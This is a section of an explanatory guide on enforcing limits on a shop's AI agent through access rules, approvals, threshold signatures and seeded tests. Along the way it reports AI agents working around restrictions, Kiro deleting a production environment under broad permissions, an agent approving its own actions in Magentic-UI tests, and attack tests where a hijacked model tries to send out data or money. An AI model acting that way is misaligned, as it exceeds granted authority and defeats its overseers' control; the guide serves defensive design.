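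## Enforcing the division through credentials and access rules

The owner's mandate to buy coffee machines protects the shop only if something outside the agent blocks purchases that break the mandate's terms. The shop's other rules about which actions need approval also need outside enforcement.

### An instruction is not an access rule

The shop could put "always ask before deleting" in its agent's instructions, and the model would usually comply. But the instruction can't stop a call from reaching the database if the model makes a mistake or a stranger's email misleads it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use, which is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model.

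With an access rule, a separate program checks each call and runs it only if the rule allows it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that an agent with no tool for sending messages can't email documents to a thief, even if a hidden instruction tells it to.

A separate check also keeps an agent from treating information as authorization. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a document can supply facts for a task without having the authority to approve a further disclosure. A customer's email may tell the agent which order to look up, but it shouldn't be able to authorize a refund.

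### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to erase the 90 duplicate customer records. In an enforced design, its request goes through six steps:

| Step | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent signs in as itself, working for the support manager | Blaming the manager for the agent's actions |
| Credential | The agent gets a token that works for ten minutes and only for requesting deletions | A thief using a stolen token next month |
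| Policy check | A separate program finds that this deletion needs two approvals | The agent deciding that it needn't ask |
| Approval | The manager and the engineer approve these 90 records, once | The agent reusing the approval for other records |
| Execution | A program that holds the database password erases the records | The agent using the password for something else |
| Log | A separate system records who asked, who approved and what ran | The agent covering up a mistake |

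**Identity.** *Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people often give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to establish who did what. Thareja and colleagues explain that the scheduler in PegasusAI Studio records an agent's job as the user's own, so its record alone can't show whether the user or the agent submitted it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative, an "on-behalf-of" token that names the user and the agent separately.

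Naming both also lets the shop limit the agent by what its user may do. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an agent's authority is the overlap of the user's rights, what the user delegated, and the scope of the current session. If the manager can't delete backups, she can't pass that power on to the agent.

**Credential.** Anyone who finds an ordinary access key can usually use it, and it may allow more than its owner realizes, as the token in the PocketOS deletion did. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and notes that some tokens can be tied to one program so that a thief can't use a copy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), began NIST's work on applying such standards to agents.

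**Policy check.** Muruaga's design sends every tool call through a gateway that checks the agent's identity, its permissions and its remaining budget, among other things. It decides whether to require approval from a score:

*I* = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × reach of the damage + *w*₃ × sensitivity of the data

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a person must approve the action if *I* exceeds a set threshold. The weights need to be chosen carefully because, with equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a completely irreversible action that scores 0.2 on each of the other two factors gets 0.47 and goes ahead without approval. That may be fine for an email about a delivery date, but the shop should add a fixed rule for permanent deletions.

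For payments, the program also has to reserve the amount before it allows the call. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could both see $50 left in the day's budget and both spend it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves the amount in a single step and only then issues a single-use credential.

In *SUDP* (2026), an agent can ask a custodian program to use a secret, such as a database password, for one operation that the user has approved, but the agent never sees the secret.

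In Muruaga's design, the gateway logs each action before running it, and refuses the action if it can't reach the log. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Someone could still delete the latest entries without breaking the chain, so the shop should regularly send the newest hash to another system.

### What these checks miss

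Muruaga tested the gateway assuming that an attacker already controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test program inserted the attacker's call directly. Attempts to send out data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the setting, and never with it. The gateway cut the success rate of attempts to destroy something from 38.6% to 4.0%.

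The gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the requests that needed approval and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those requests.

Much of the protection came from forbidding combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending a message outside. Somebody has to list these combinations, and in another set of tests, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The gateway also does not track combinations across sessions, so an agent could read the data in one session and send it in the next.

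Harmful actions that the agent had permission to take were harder to stop. In that second set, 60.4% of the attacks that did direct harm with a single action still got through, because the gateway doesn't check every argument of a call. An access rule can let the shop's agent issue refunds and cap their size, but it can't check whether a customer's coffee machine is broken.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a system that Amazon's cloud customers use to examine their costs stopped working. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and Amazon replied the next day. The table draws on Amazon's published statement and two articles that summarize both sides, The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

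| | Financial Times account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A 13-hour interruption | A brief, "extremely limited event" affecting one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which could happen with any tool or by hand |
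| Permissions | Amazon treated the agent as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which was not "an AI autonomy issue" |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorization by default |
| Other incidents | An earlier outage involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

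Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to blame the permissions rather than the agent.

But the two accounts are compatible on the main cause. If an agent inherits an engineer's overly broad permissions, both the role and the agent's choice contribute to the outage. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, which is also why the role should have been narrower before anyone gave it to an agent. Kiro's default of asking first wouldn't be enough, because the person it asks may be the engineer who wants the job finished.

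Amazon then required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This adds a second person, but approving access is different from approving a command. If a colleague gives the shop's engineer access to the live database for an afternoon, the engineer's coding agent could still delete the database unless the role excludes deletion or somebody also reviews that command.

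The Kiro team's own agent for investigating outages has much narrower access. Somarouthu (2026) writes in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that the agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts and that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. One night, it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm, and the engineer on call decided what to do.

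Narrow credentials don't help when a person carries out an agent's bad advice. In March 2026, after outages on its retail site, Amazon said that one of them involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a report that an executive had promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the site. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

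### Software that requires two people

Google staff can see customer data only if another person approves the request, according to the company's description of its privileged access. Engineers can send risky commands to a *safe proxy*, a program that reviews, approves and runs them, instead of logging in to the server themselves. The proxies also record every operation and limit how often anyone can restart machines.

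A proxy is easier to control if it offers a few narrow functions. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, recommends functions that act on a specific item over ones that accept commands written in a full programming language. The shop could replace its agent's free-text database tool with one that takes a list of customer numbers and erases up to 100 matching records. The policy program could then check every call without interpreting a database command.

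Businesses can buy similar controls:

| | Google Workspace | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Selected administrator settings, such as those for two-step login | A fixed list of operations, such as opening a route to an isolated backup |
| Who approves | Another administrator with the right privileges | At least two members of a team of 3 to 20 |
| What helps the approver | The setting before and after the change | A separate approval portal |
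| If nobody answers | The request expires after three days | The operation doesn't run without enough approvals |

These details come from Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* and an AWS setup guide. The shop's "erase customer" function isn't on either product's list of protected actions, so the shop would have to build an approval check into its own proxy.

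Google's settings also show how easily a rule can miss one route. Approval for changes made through the administrator website is separate from approval for changes made through the API, which an agent would normally use. An organization that turned on only the first might think it had covered both. Railway had a similar gap when its 48-hour delay covered its website but not its API.

Software teams have long used a form of co-signature. Sites such as GitHub and GitLab can protect a *branch*, a version of the code that others depend on, so that nobody can add a change until another developer approves it. The vendor C1 calls this multi-party authorization and notes that changes to particular files can require approval from particular people.

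If the engineer tells his coding agent to write a change and then approves it himself, the site records two accounts, but only one person has made a decision. For changes to the live server, the shop should require approval from someone who didn't give the agent the task.

### Keys that nobody holds whole

An approval in software depends on the program that checks it. Someone who takes over the shop's payment proxy also gets the payment key inside it, and can pay without any approvals. A *threshold signature* removes this weakness by dividing the key into shares. With three shares, for example, any two holders can sign a payment together, and the whole key never exists in one place.

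The usual method makes the key the value of a line at *x* = 0. Suppose the key is 5 and the line is *y* = 5 + 3*x*. The manager gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 8, the agent gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 11, and the engineer gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 14. Any two of these values determine the line, and so the key, but one value isn't enough.

To sign, the holders don't reveal their shares. Say the signature requires multiplying the key by 4, a number computed from the payment's details. The manager multiplies her share by 4 and gets 32, and the agent's signing program gets 44. Combining these gives

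2 × 32 − 44 = 20 = 4 × 5

This is the result the whole key would have produced, although nobody put the key together. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by dividing by 4. Real schemes use enormous numbers and add fresh random values to each contribution, so the signature doesn't reveal the key. The participants can also create the shares jointly, so that none of them has the whole key even at the start.

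The bank or network receives one ordinary signature and can verify it without any information about the shares. Unlike the signatures from a multi-signature wallet, this one usually doesn't show who took part, so the shop needs its own record of the signers.

Suppose the agent and two people each hold one share, and any two shares can sign a payment. The agent can't pay alone, and the people can pay without it if it breaks down. But if the agent signs a payment it proposes, only one person has to agree. That would suit a $400 refund. When an action needs two people's approval, the agent shouldn't hold a share. Two copies of the agent should never hold separate shares, because together they could sign without any person agreeing.

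The model shouldn't be able to read the agent's share, because a hidden instruction could get the model to reveal it. A separate program should hold the share and use it only for payments within fixed limits. That program then also checks the manager's proposed payments against those limits.

A threshold signature protects the key but doesn't ensure that the signers understand what they are approving. Dividing the key would not have helped Bybit's signers, who used separate keys to approve a transaction that was falsely displayed to them.

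### When approvers don't answer

A larger team makes it easier to reach two approvers, but it also makes it more likely that two people will approve a bad request. If each approver is available 80% of the time, expanding the team from three people to five raises the chance of reaching two from 90% to 99%. But if everyone sees the request, any two can approve it, and each person independently misses 30% of bad deletions, the same expansion raises the share of bad deletions that are approved from 22% to 47%. So one refusal should block the action, and the agent shouldn't choose whom to ask.

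The shop can also name a deputy before the manager goes on vacation and have the deputy's powers expire when she returns. This is safer than having the manager share her password. Requests should reach approvers through a route the agent doesn't control. *AI Identity* describes a method in which the login service sends the request to a device the user registered earlier, and gives the agent a token only after the user agrees.

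AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that must run immediately. In emergencies, Google's engineers use *breakglass* access, which bypasses the usual authorization completely.

Reviewing this access afterwards matters because it is so powerful. Barrett and colleagues describe teams that go through the past week's breakglass uses at a regular meeting. Teammates know what a job normally requires, so they can notice when someone opens a resource they didn't need. If each use is linked to a ticket number, software can also check, for example, that an employee looked only at the data of the customer on the ticket.

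If the engineer opens an unrestricted session at night, the log may still show when he logged in but not what he did. Barrett and colleagues take frequent emergency use as a sign that the team needs a safer tool for that job. If the shop's disk keeps filling up, the engineer could build a function that only moves temporary files to a spare disk. Each use would leave a record the manager can understand.

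The agent may take the few emergency actions that the shop has allowed in advance, but a person should hold the breakglass credential, because an agent that held it could bypass every other rule by deciding that something was urgent.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

The shop's agent might pass the day's refunds to a second agent. The second agent should get no more authority than the first, and usually less. Muruaga writes this rule as

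*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Here *S*₁ is what the first agent may do, *S*₂ is what the second agent's role allows, and the left side is the set of permissions the second agent receives. The second agent may use only the resources *R*, actions *A* and kinds of data *D* that appear in both, and it must obey the forbidden combinations *X* from either. The gateway computes these permissions, so neither agent can widen them.

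The agent could also narrow the credential itself before passing it on. With OAuth, the most widely used standard for giving programs limited access, only the server that issues a token can narrow it, according to *AIP* (2026). *Macaroons*, a kind of token from 2014, let the holder do so, and a Google DeepMind proposal for delegation between agents builds on them. Each new restriction goes through a one-way function *H* together with the previous signature:

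*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "refunds only")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "up to $50")

The first agent passes on *s*₂ and the list of restrictions. The second agent can add another restriction but can't work backwards to *s*₁ to remove the $50 limit. The payment service, which knows the secret behind *s*₀, repeats the calculation to check the token. This works best inside one business, where the shop can trust every service that checks tokens.

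Helpers also have to share the agent's daily limit. If the agent has $600 left and starts three helpers, each helper's token might allow $600, so the payment service has to subtract all their refunds from the same $600. The action history used to check for forbidden combinations has to cover the whole group, or one helper could read private data and pass it to another that sends it out.

Stopping a parent agent doesn't necessarily stop its helpers. Zhou and Zhang point out that a helper can keep working after its parent has changed the plan. They also describe a system in which a shared helper keeps its access while at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. That is useful if the manager and the bookkeeper both rely on the same helper, but in an emergency the shop has to cut off every chain. If it misses one, tokens that expire after ten minutes limit the damage.

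### No agent approves itself

The approval program should stop proposers from approving their own requests, as a bank's maker-checker software does. Comparing account names isn't enough for agents, because a second copy of the agent, or a helper it started, has a different name. The program should therefore trace each agent back to whoever started it and refuse approvals from anywhere in the proposer's chain.

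The agent must also be unable to pose as a person. In Microsoft's tests of Magentic-UI, an agent logged in to its own interface and approved its own actions. Since May 2026, AWS (2026) has required people who approve access to certain isolated backups to enter a six-digit code that it sends them by email. This stops a thief who has only an approver's password, but the shop's agent, which answers customers' email, could get the code if it can also read the manager's mailbox. A hardware key that she has to touch or a phone app that the agent can't reach would be safer.

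Changing the rules has to be at least as hard as taking the actions they control. On AWS, an administrator can ask to change or delete an approval team, but the change takes effect only if the team approves it, according to another edition of AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*. The shop could keep its agent's permissions in a file on a protected branch. The agent could propose an edit, but the owner and the engineer would both have to approve it, and the agent's credentials wouldn't work on the server that applies the file.

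The shop can require approval for some permission changes and not others. Zhou and Zhang describe Progent, a system that requires approval when a policy expands. Similarly, the shop's agent could give up its power to issue refunds if it detects an attack, but would need a person's approval to get it back.

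## Testing the arrangement and changing who holds what

Credentials and access rules make the shop's agent keep to the division of authority, but they can't show whether the division is good. The manager may be missing half the bad refunds, or spending hours on requests the agent nearly always gets right.

### What to measure

| Measure | How the shop gets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Count the known bad requests that approvers let through in tests | The tests may be easier than real mistakes |
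| False refusals | Have a second person recheck a random sample of refusals | Both people may misunderstand the same thing |
| Time to decide | Log when someone opens each request and when she answers | A long gap may be a phone call |
| Share of requests opened before approval | Log whether the approver opened the details | Opening a request isn't reading it |
| Successful restorations | Restore data in drills, and record how long it takes and what is missing | A small practice database restores faster than the real one |
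| Actions in the wrong tier | Compare a random sample of the agent's log with the shop's list of actions | A sample can skip rare actions, so the shop should check every permanent deletion |

If the manager approved 300 refunds last month and opened only 60 of them, the other 240 approvals protected nothing. Bad requests that she approved are harder to count because they look just like good ones in the log, so the shop has to test for them.

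### Slipping bad requests among the real ones

In a seeded test, somebody adds known bad requests to an approver's queue and records which ones she refuses. Many airports test their baggage screeners this way, using software called *threat image projection*. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test.

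In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores reflect real skill. They analyzed about 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those who did better on the test images also found more of the real items.

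Each screener had to see about 100 test images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected differences between people rather than luck. Buser and colleagues recommend reaching at least 80% before a score has consequences for anyone. That took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last. By then, screeners were finding nearly all the test images, perhaps because they had improved or had seen the same images before. An airport should replace its easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%.

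Tests also have to look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one test image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that fixing the badly aligned images would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so most of the screeners' score didn't depend on this clue.

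Suppose the shop's manager reviews 2,400 real refund requests in six months, and the shop adds one test for every 24 of them, or 100 tests. If she misses 30 of the tests, her true miss rate on such requests is probably between 22% and 40%. The shop can base the tests on past mistakes, with the names and amounts changed. The approval program must never carry out a test request, even if she approves it. She should know that tests happen, as the screeners did, and that refusing a bad request is right whether or not it is a test.

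### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

Seeded tests may also improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 publications and found that people became readier to answer that nothing was there, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other things. The shop's manager may likewise be able to recognize a bad refund and still approve it, because nearly all refunds are fine.

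People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Tests spread among the real cases can work too. In an experiment with 32 students, such tests raised detection of rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). But when students looked for two kinds of target and the tests contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. The shop's tests should therefore include every kind of bad refund it knows about, such as inflated amounts and parcels that never came back. They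 may not help with a new kind of fraud.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports less encouraging results. It compared two people viewing each simulated scan with one person viewing it among many planted targets. In the more realistic experiment, the planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. The shop should check whether false refusals rise after it introduces tests.

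Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image made people even more inclined to say that nothing was there, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. So the software should tell the manager at once how she did on a test, but it shouldn't tell her she was right after each ordinary approval. All these experiments involved searching pictures, so the effects may be larger or smaller when someone compares a refund with an order.

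For something as rare as deleting old backups, 100 tests could take decades. The manager and the engineer could instead judge a few practice requests, some of them bad, just before the real one. The timing matters because, as Chen and Howe note, the benefit of a burst of practice fades within a few dozen images.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about

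3 / *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were reporting no complications from new operations. The rule works well when *n* is above 30, so the table uses the exact formula for smaller values of *n*.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Time at 200 requests a day |
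|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | About an hour |
| 59 | 5% | 7 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use this formula in a program that decides when a coding agent may stop asking for approval. The operator sets a tolerable failure rate, and the program calculates how many consecutive clean approvals the agent needs. Taneja and Weber criticize the common rule of ten clean approvals, which leaves a failure rate of 25.9% possible.

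But if the shop requires a run of clean approvals and restarts the count after each failure, an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time will still reach 59 in a row eventually, after 392 approvals on average. The shop should set the number of cases beforehand and count every failure among them. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

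A failure also counts only if somebody notices it. If people notice a share *d* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*), so at 70% the shop needs about 43,000 clean cases. A manager who approves everything unread can produce a perfect record even when the agent makes mistakes, which is another reason to run seeded tests. The cases also have to be independent, so 9,000 copies of the same email should count as close to one case.

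At 200 requests a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows about seven failures a year. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints (2026)* makes a similar point about testing whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. If the agent fails on every run, that is evidence about single attempts, but an agent in use may get many.

### When an old record stops counting

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases will be like past ones. A model update breaks this assumption because the new version may read the same ambiguous email differently. The shop can have the new version propose refunds for 500 old cases without carrying them out, and compare the results. But even a perfect result would leave new kinds of fraud untested.

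A new tool adds actions that an agent's track record doesn't cover, and it may make old actions riskier. An agent that has made no mistakes with refunds might use a new tool to send them as gift cards, which customers can spend before anyone notices an error. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from one class toward another.

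Adversaries distort the calculation most, because a fraudster who finds a photograph that fools the agent will send it repeatedly. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until the test is over, though continued monitoring and the power to withdraw permission limit the harm. The shop should therefore keep checking a random sample after it removes an approval.

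### Moving an action to another tier

An agent's authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should, as when Claude Code users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* recommends using evidence of an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents (2026)* adds that a person must explicitly approve and document each increase in the agent's autonomy.

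*The Digital Apprentice (2026)* proposes testing each of an agent's skills by dividing the agent's work into batches and calculating the share of outputs that a person had to correct. A low share can support promoting the skill, but a person must authorize the promotion. A share above a set limit demotes the skill automatically. Like a clean record, a low share can be misleading, because a reviewer who stops paying attention also stops making corrections.

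*Soei (2026)* sets out five levels of autonomy for coding agents and the evidence required for each. An agent that only suggests code needs no evidence, while one that releases code unattended needs signed records of its work, a log that others can replay, and automatic demotion if its results worsen, for example after a model upgrade.

The shop could adopt these rules:

| | To a freer tier | Back to a stricter tier |
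|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A number of cases fixed beforehand, and a measured miss rate for the approvers | One serious failure, too many small ones, or a new model or tool |
| Scope | One action, within a stated range of amounts | Every action that the same fault could affect |
| Who decides | The owner | The software, or anyone at the shop |
| When | At a scheduled review | Immediately |
| How long it lasts | Until a set date, unless the owner renews it | Until the next full review |

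The rules are stricter for promotion than for demotion because a mistaken promotion may lose data or money, while a mistaken demotion wastes some time. *Making Agents More Consistent (2026)* likewise requires a person to authorize each promotion but requires no authorization for a demotion. It also states that "The agent never sets its own autonomy."

The agent's own record isn't enough to justify giving it more authority. If the agent keeps the log, it may leave out its mistakes, so the bookkeeper should take the figures from the payment service. Even accurate figures would cover a period when the manager was stopping some of those mistakes. A request from the agent isn't enough either, because a customer's email may have prompted it. The manager shouldn't decide alone, since the change would reduce her own workload.

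### Gradual trust or fixed limits

Gradual trust reduces the number of approvals people have to give. Endless approvals use up their attention, and Taneja and Weber warn that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them too often. Gradual trust works well for small refunds, where mistakes are common enough to measure and cheap enough to learn from.

Evidence accumulates too slowly to justify dropping approval for actions with the worst possible outcomes. At 200 permanent deletions a month, the shop would need 36 years to collect the necessary 87,000 clean cases, and it would have replaced the model many times by then.

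Taneja and Weber therefore never let 13 of their 33 classes of action run unattended, whatever the agent's record. Jarmak also keeps a permanent minimum of approval. Such a minimum needn't mean many approval requests. When Taneja and Weber had an agent install software add-ons, only 25 of the 170 actions that their program stopped belonged to the permanently restricted classes. They chose add-ons whose instructions included such actions, so the share in ordinary work could well be smaller. But they work for the company behind the program, and they tested only one model.

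A fixed limit could become a nuisance if agents turn out to be more reliable than the people who check them. The shop can then make the action reversible, as it did with the soft delete, instead of waiting for the agents to build a longer track record.

### Should the agent refund up to $500 alone?

The shop's agent refunds up to $50 without asking. After six months, the manager suggests raising the limit to $500. The model and tools haven't changed in that time, and she has caught 70 of 100 seeded tests. The bookkeeper splits the records by amount:

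| | $50 to $200 | $200 to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds proposed | 1,800 | 600 |
| Average amount | $110 | $340 |
| Wrong refunds the manager caught | 9 (0.5%) | 14 (2.3%) |
| Estimated wrong refunds, including those she missed | 13 (0.7%) | 20 (3.3%) |
| Loss prevented per review, if the shop can recover half | $0.28 | $3.97 |
| Cost per review | $1.20 | $1.20 |

Under the approval rule, the agent should issue refunds of up to $200 on its own and keep asking for approval of larger ones. Reviews caught few bad refunds, so the bookkeeper checks whether chance could change this result. It holds at 95% confidence, because each review prevents at most $0.48 in losses on the smaller refunds and at least $2.40 on the larger ones.

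Averaging all 2,400 refunds would have been misleading. The average refund was $168 and the manager found about 1% of them to be wrong, so a review would seem to prevent only $0.80 in wrong refunds. The shop might then have raised the limit to $500.

If she had caught no wrong refunds among the 600 larger ones, the 3/*n* rule would have put the share of refunds she catches as wrong below 0.5%. A review would then have prevented at most $0.85 in losses on an average refund in that range, so the shop could have let the agent issue most of them.

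The owner raises the limit to $200. This saves the manager about 7.5 hours a month, but the bookkeeper spends 2.5 hours checking a random 100 of the newly automatic refunds. The shop can expect to lose about $80 a month to wrong refunds that the manager would have caught.

If the bookkeeper finds three or more wrong refunds in a month's sample, the limit drops back to $50. At the current error rate, this would happen by chance in about 3% of months. If the error rate jumped to 5%, a month's sample would trigger the rule 88% of the time. But reviewing refunds near the $200 limit becomes worthwhile once 1.7% of refunds are wrong, and at that rate a month's sample would trigger the rule only 24% of the time.

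A slow rise could go unnoticed for months, so the shop also needs a cap on the total. The owner sets it at $2,500 in any 24 hours across all copies of the agent, and keeps the limits for each order and customer. The bookkeeper also watches for a cluster of claims just under $200, a possible sign of fraud.

The permission expires after six months, or sooner if the model or the refund tool changes. Meanwhile, the shop starts requiring the warehouse to confirm a return before any refund above $200. If that prevents most of the wrong refunds in that range, the owner can consider raising the limit at the next review.
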